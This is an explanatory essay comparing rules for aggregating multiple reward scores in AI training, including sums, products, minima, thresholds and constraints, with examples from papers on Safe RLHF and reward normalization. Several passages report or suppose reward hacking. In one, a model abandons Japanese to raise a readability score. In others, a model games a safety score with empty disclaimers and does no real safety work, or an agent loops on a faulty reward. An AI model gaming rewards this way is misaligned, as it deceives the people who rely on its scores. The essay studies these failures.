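| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Normalized sum | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained on the plain sum of rewards learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one case it replied in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing the rewards prevented this without replacing the sum with a product, so badly matched scales, rather than addition itself, may explain some cases where a model sacrifices one value for another.

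A normalized sum still trades components at a fixed rate within each group and sets no minimum for any component. Suppose the options are (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). Both components already range from 0 to 1, so dividing by the range changes nothing, and the sum ranks the balanced option last.

Normalized scores also depend on the available options. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications and is torn between two versions of utilitarianism. Here are their scores:

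| Proposal | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, converting each column to a scale from 0 to 1 and adding with equal weights gives the disease project 1.4 and the other two proposals 1. Including the experiment, which nobody would choose, puts cash transfers ahead of the disease project by 1.86 to 1.83. A product with zero at each theory's worst score changes the top choice in the same way, and both rules avoid the change if only the options on the frontier are used to set the scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider the two rules about equally good in this respect, and they tentatively prefer a weighted sum that normalizes the theories using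 only those options to bargaining.

### When equal influence makes rankings worse

Normalizing is supposed to stop some criteria from having more influence than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested whether equal influence is better. For each criterion, it measured the gap between a judge's average scores for replies that met the criterion and replies that didn't. It then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap.

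With Mistral-7B as the judge, this made the rankings worse. The share of groups that the total score ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another. Converting the scores to probabilities first gave the same pattern. The share rose only with pass-or-fail scores on the second dataset, from 2.30% to 3.01%.

A small gap often means that the judge is bad at assessing that criterion, and dividing scores by the gap magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose one criterion has a gap of 20 and another a gap of 1, and the scores for both have random errors of about 2. After rescaling, the errors are about 0.1 and 2, so the unreliable criterion can dominate the ranking. The experiment used sums, but an unreliable criterion should have less influence in a product too. Dividing its scores by a constant won't reduce its influence in a product, so the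 designer has to lower its exponent.

Limiting extreme scores improved the results. The method estimated a typical low and high score for each group of replies and moved any score outside that range to its nearest end. This raised the share of correct rankings from 75.30% to 77.22% on the first dataset and from 14.87% to 16.11% on the second. Models trained on the limited scores also did better on a writing benchmark, averaging 52.2, compared with 45.8 for models trained on the original scores and 43.3 before training.

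The importance weights supplied with the first dataset lowered accuracy in four of ten settings compared with equal weights, and made no difference in two. Weights learned from labelled examples improved accuracy in nine of the ten. Replacing Mistral-7B with a better judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more than limiting the scores did. With Qwen3.6-27B, the original scores ranked 84.89% of groups correctly on the first dataset and 36.99% on the second.

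## What can still be lost, and when do other rules protect better?

A product doesn't protect a value that is left out of it, and if a value is measured badly, the product protects its score but not necessarily the value itself. A product also magnifies errors in scores near zero, and it can't rank options if every option scores zero on some value. Constraints and thresholds protect better when a value has a known minimum level that gains elsewhere should not offset. Taking the minimum or soft minimum of the scores is better when they share a scale and the lowest one matters most. A plain sum is better when high scores do make up for low ones.

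### Values left out of the product

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person's utility rises with every attribute, including the omitted ones. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The paper proves that if the robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level.

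To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its lowest level in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise an attribute its objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the state can't have been final.

Every step of the argument still works for a product if some feasible state puts all the included components above zero. The product's maximum is then positive, and raising any included component from there would raise the product further. The argument fails only if an included component stays at zero whatever the robot does, because the product is then always zero. In that case the robot has no reason either to use up the omitted values or to spare them.

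Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers include only those two in the system's objective.

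Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and maximizes the product of the first two scores, revenue and engagement. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). If the first two scores rise together and the last two fall together, true utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to 14.1. Maximizing an equally weighted sum of revenue and engagement leads to the same endpoint.

If the designers' true utility were a product of all four scores, leaving two of them out would be even worse, because true utility would rise from 49 to 625 and then fall to zero. People who believe more strongly that no value can replace another therefore have more reason to worry about an incomplete list.

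The losses can be unlimited if an omitted attribute can keep falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for cases in which moving the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when the benefits of the attributes and the resources they require each add up, raising any attribute by one unit always takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and further gains in each attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they take.

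The simplest remedy they propose is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. In the example, this is safe but useless, because diversity and well-being would stay at 7, leaving no room to improve the other two. They get a better result by also letting the person change the objective regularly. At each stage, the robot may change only the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to their cost. It would first move revenue and diversity to 5 each, then do the same with engagement and well-being, which gives the best possible total of 20.

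This solution converges to the best state under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, but somebody has to know how much every attribute matters. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

Setting lower targets also helps. If the system only had to reach 3 for revenue and 3 for engagement, it would not need to reduce diversity and well-being below about 6.4 each. A product, by contrast, keeps rewarding further increases.

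### Values measured by a poor proxy

The guarantees described so far apply to scores, so they protect the underlying values only to the extent that the scores measure them accurately. Suppose a developer wants a model to be both useful and safe, and the model has one unit of effort to divide. Effort spent on usefulness adds one point of usefulness per unit. Real safety work adds one point per unit to the safety score, while disclaimers add three points per unit to that score without making anything safer.

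Maximizing the product puts half the effort into usefulness and half into disclaimers. The safety score is 1.5, half of its maximum, so the strong guarantee holds. But the model has done no safety work. Maximizing the sum would do no better, since it would put all the effort into disclaimers.

Even a small mistake in a reward can have this effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward function is correct except in one state, which is useful only as a step towards the goal. The faulty reward there is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. But after reaching the goal, the agent would have to spend a very long time in another state before it could earn much again, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. If this reward were one component of a product, the product would protect the time spent at that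 step.

### Errors near zero

A product depends on proportional changes, so the same error matters more when a score is low. If a reading can be off by 0.4 in either direction, the highest possible reading for a true score of 8 is about 1.1 times the lowest. For a true score of 0.5, it is nine times the lowest.

With a product, one wrong low score can make a good option lose. Suppose one reply deserves 9 on each of five criteria and another deserves 5 on each. The judge mistakenly gives the better reply 0.2 on one criterion.

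| Rule | Better reply, no error | Better reply, one error | Other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 9 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Minimum | 9 | 0.2 | 5 |

The better reply still has the higher average, but the other reply has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum. A mistake in the other reply's favour would do less harm because the scale ends at 10, and raising one of that reply's scores from 5 to 10 would increase its geometric mean only to 5.7.

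Rescaling can turn a tiny error into a low score. In *OneTrans-GSR*, the worst list in each batch gets 0.0001 on an objective and the best gets 1, even if their estimated purchase rates are 0.500 and 0.501. With four equally weighted objectives, this difference, which may be noise, changes the reward by a factor of 10.

A floor constant limits the damage but weakens the protection. Another remedy is to measure low scores again before acting on them. If a judge misreads a criterion 10% of the time, independently on each reading, the median of three readings is wrong at most 2.8% of the time.

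### Values that stay at zero

Sometimes no option can raise a value above zero. If no treatment can restore a patient's sight, one treatment might score (0, 9, 9) for sight, comfort and mobility, and another (0, 1, 1). Both products are zero, so the product ranks the treatments equally even though the first is much better for comfort and mobility.

The designer can break the tie by dropping sight from the product. But sight would then have no effect on the product, even if a treatment became available.

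A value that is very hard to raise causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent divides a budget of one unit among three values that yield 10, 2 and 0.001 points per unit. With equal exponents, maximizing the product still spends a third of the budget on the last value, for a gain of about 0.0003 points. Maximizing the minimum would waste even more, as it did with Oscar the Grouch. If the last yield falls to zero, the product is zero for every split, so all splits tie.

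### Five options and six rules

Other rules fail in different ways. The next table gives each rule's formula, with scores of x and thresholds of t.

| Rule | Formula | Guarantee | What somebody must set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | Highest weighted total | Units and weights |
| Product | x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ | No avoidable zeros | Zero points and exponents |
| Minimum | the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | Highest possible lowest score | A common scale |
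| Soft minimum | −log(e^(−x₁) + … + e^(−xₙ)) | Lowest score within log n of the best possible | A common scale and its unit |
| Ordered thresholds | maximize the smaller of x₁ and t₁, then break ties with the smaller of x₂ and t₂, and so on | First value reaches its threshold if any option allows it | Thresholds and their order |
| Constraint | maximize x₂ among options with x₁ ≥ t₁ | Constrained value meets its limit, if any option does | The limit |

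Suppose a developer has five versions of a system, scored for safety and usefulness.

| Option | Safety | Usefulness | Sum | Product | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 17 | 42 | 3.00 | 3 |
| C | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 36 | 4.47 | 4.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 4.31 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 2.98 | 3 |

The sum picks A, the product B, the soft minimum C and the minimum D. If safety must be at least 6, a constraint leaves only E, and ordered thresholds with safety first also pick E. Whether any of these choices is a mistake depends on how much safety is needed. B scores 3 on safety, so the product has picked a dangerous system if that level is dangerous, but if it is acceptable, the constraint has given up 11 points of usefulness unnecessarily.

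Real models can produce the same disagreement. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* reports on a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. One training run used fixed equal weights, and another gave more weight to whichever rewards had improved most recently. The proposed method, AMRP, gives more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. The paper reports the three scores and their average, and the geometric mean and minimum can be calculated from the scores.

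| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 25.6 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| More weight to improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 51.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 60.7 |

The geometric mean is highest for the third model, which is less accurate than the untrained model. It is also higher for the model trained with fixed weights, which lost 18 points of accuracy, than for the one trained with AMRP. Choosing the model with the highest minimum score would select AMRP, and so would requiring that accuracy not fall. The product gives a poor ranking here because it treats the three scores as equally important, even though a neatly formatted wrong answer is close to worthless. A larger exponent on accuracy could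 change the ranking, but a constraint expresses the requirement more directly.

The experiment shows that a weighted sum can protect a neglected value if the weights change during training, though it did not include training on a product. The researchers warn that rebalancing rewards does not check whether the rewards are valid. Multiplying them does not check this either.

### The minimum and the soft minimum

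The minimum suits cases in which the components are directly comparable and the worst-off one should take priority. MaxMin-RLHF applies this rule to groups of people with different preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the method as learning a reward for each group, then maximizing the lowest average reward among the groups, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

One bad reward model can then determine the whole result, so small groups need reliable scores. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses data from the whole population to learn features that the groups' preferences share.

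The minimum's main drawback is that a tiny gain in the lowest value outweighs any loss in another. For example, it ranks (5, 5) above (4.9, 1,000). A soft minimum avoids such extreme choices, but its choice depends on the units. Multiplying every score in the table of five options by 10 makes the soft minimum pick D. Dividing the original scores by 10 makes it pick B, and dividing them by 100 makes it pick A. The same formula can therefore behave like a minimum, a product or a sum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) lists smooth versions of several objectives and includes an explicit constant for how sharp the approximation should be.

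A soft minimum also accepts negative scores, which is why Gao and colleagues used one. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several rules of this kind. One of them adds up

1 − e^(−x)

over the components, which ranks options in the same way as the soft minimum in the table. Another, called SFELLA, uses this curve only at or below zero and log(1 + x) above it. When all the scores are positive, SFELLA is therefore the logarithm of a product with a floor constant of 1.

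With the first curve, one component can never add more than 1, so no score on a second component can make up for a score of −1. SFELLA has no such limit, but the required gain grows very quickly with the loss. Making up for a score of −3 takes a score of about 194 million on the other component.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an earlier version of the first rule in a small simulated world where an agent had to balance food, drink and gold. When the gold was worth 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while the other agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent ended up with slightly less food and drink. A designer who wants an agent to use good opportunities would prefer SFELLA, but one who cares only about avoiding shortages might not.

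### Thresholds in order of priority

Ordered thresholds are useful when one value clearly comes first and has a point at which it is good enough. Unlike a minimum, they don't require different values to be scored on the same scale, because the agent compares each value's scores only with each other and with that value's threshold. Errors in a score above the threshold don't matter unless they push it below.

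The drawback is an abrupt change at the threshold. With a safety threshold of 6, the rule ranks (6, 0) above (5.9, 20). It also gives no credit for safety above 6, even when the extra safety would mean giving up very little of the other value.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with ordered thresholds in four small tasks, such as carrying bottles without leaving broken ones behind. By the end of training, they did equally well in three of the tasks. SFELLA made fewer mistakes while learning to carry breakable bottles. The agent with thresholds sometimes stopped completing that task because its random exploration made every useful action look too risky. But the thresholds did better in a task that involved pushing a box out of the way.

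Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to perform better when they changed the scale of the safety-related reward. The results were mixed, with SFELLA ahead in 5 of 16 comparisons and behind in 2. The thresholds had been tuned for these tasks, and choosing good thresholds would be harder with dozens of values.

A product can also be combined with thresholds. Zhao and colleagues evaluate sets of solutions for several parties by multiplying the parties' scores. They also specify how far each party will move from its own best solutions, and they penalize solutions outside the range that everyone accepts. Without the penalty, a result could look balanced even though nobody would agree to it.

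### Constraints and safe RLHF

Constraints suit a value with a limit that no benefit elsewhere should override, such as a maximum dose of a drug. ProRubric's failure clauses work similarly within each group of criteria.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies a constraint to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost, or harmfulness, of a reply. Write r for the helpfulness score, c for the cost and d for the limit. Training maximizes the average of r while keeping the average of c at or below d. In practice, the language model maximizes

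r − λ(c − d),

and training adjusts the weight λ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmlessness matters more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. The model is maximizing a weighted sum at every moment, but the developer chooses the result they want instead of guessing the weight that leads to it.

The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, but did not test a product. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the two moderate weights did worse than the constraint. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while helpfulness improved. Each round also added new training data, including prompts written to provoke harmful replies, so the constraint alone doesn't explain these changes.

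A limit on average harm still allows a safe reply to offset an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two replies whose harm scores are −10 and 5, where any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. Averaging components before multiplying them hides bad outcomes in the same way.

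The RePO method replaces negative costs with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and training keeps penalizing the unsafe reply. The table shows the share of safe replies from a small model, Alpaca-7B.

| Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF, limit on the average | 90.6% | 51.2% |
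| RePO, limit on every reply | 96.1% | 72.0% |

RePO also made the model slightly more helpful, as measured by the reward model. But the limit is a training target, and the trained model still breaks it. The two columns also show how much the safety results depend on the proxy. The first column comes from the same cost model that RePO trained against, and GPT-4 judged far more of the replies unsafe. Part of this gap may arise because GPT-4 judged replies to a mostly different set of prompts.

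*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another recent method constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just its average. In all these methods, somebody has to choose the limit. If it is too strict, no model can meet it, and if it is too loose, the model can incur costs all the way up to it.

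A constraint can also protect one value while another gets worse. Lu and Jiang tested a constraint method and a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its target. On one Qwen2.5 model, both reached about 44% accuracy, compared with 36% for a weighted sum. But their replies were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%.

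### When a sum is better

Sometimes people want a gain in one value to make up for a loss in another. Suppose one health programme would save 100 lives in one city and none in another, and a second would save 40 in each. The second has the higher product but saves 20 fewer lives. If every life counts equally wherever it is, the sum is the right rule, though somebody might defend the second programme as fairer to the two cities. The sum is also right for costs that come out of one budget, since a household that wants to spend less has no reason to care whether it saves on heating or electricity.

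*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up the utilities of many users when training on their preferences. It notes that the theorem is about gambles, whereas the paper's utilities describe outcomes that are certain. The theorem therefore supports adding up the utilities only if they also reflect how users feel about risk.

The choice of rule may make little difference when the same options do well on everything. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) combined two scores for each of several prompting strategies, using ordinary, geometric and harmonic means. The top three strategies were the same under every rule, and no strategy moved by more than one place. However, the ordinary mean gave unbalanced strategies higher scores, in one case 0.392 compared with 0.224 under the harmonic mean.

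A sum is also better when several scores are noisy measurements of the same thing. Suppose a student takes many tests of one skill and scores 2 on half of them and 10 on the other half, with only luck making the difference. Another student scores 5 every time. Their ordinary averages are 6 and 5, but their geometric means are about 4.5 and 5, so a product would rank the weaker student first.
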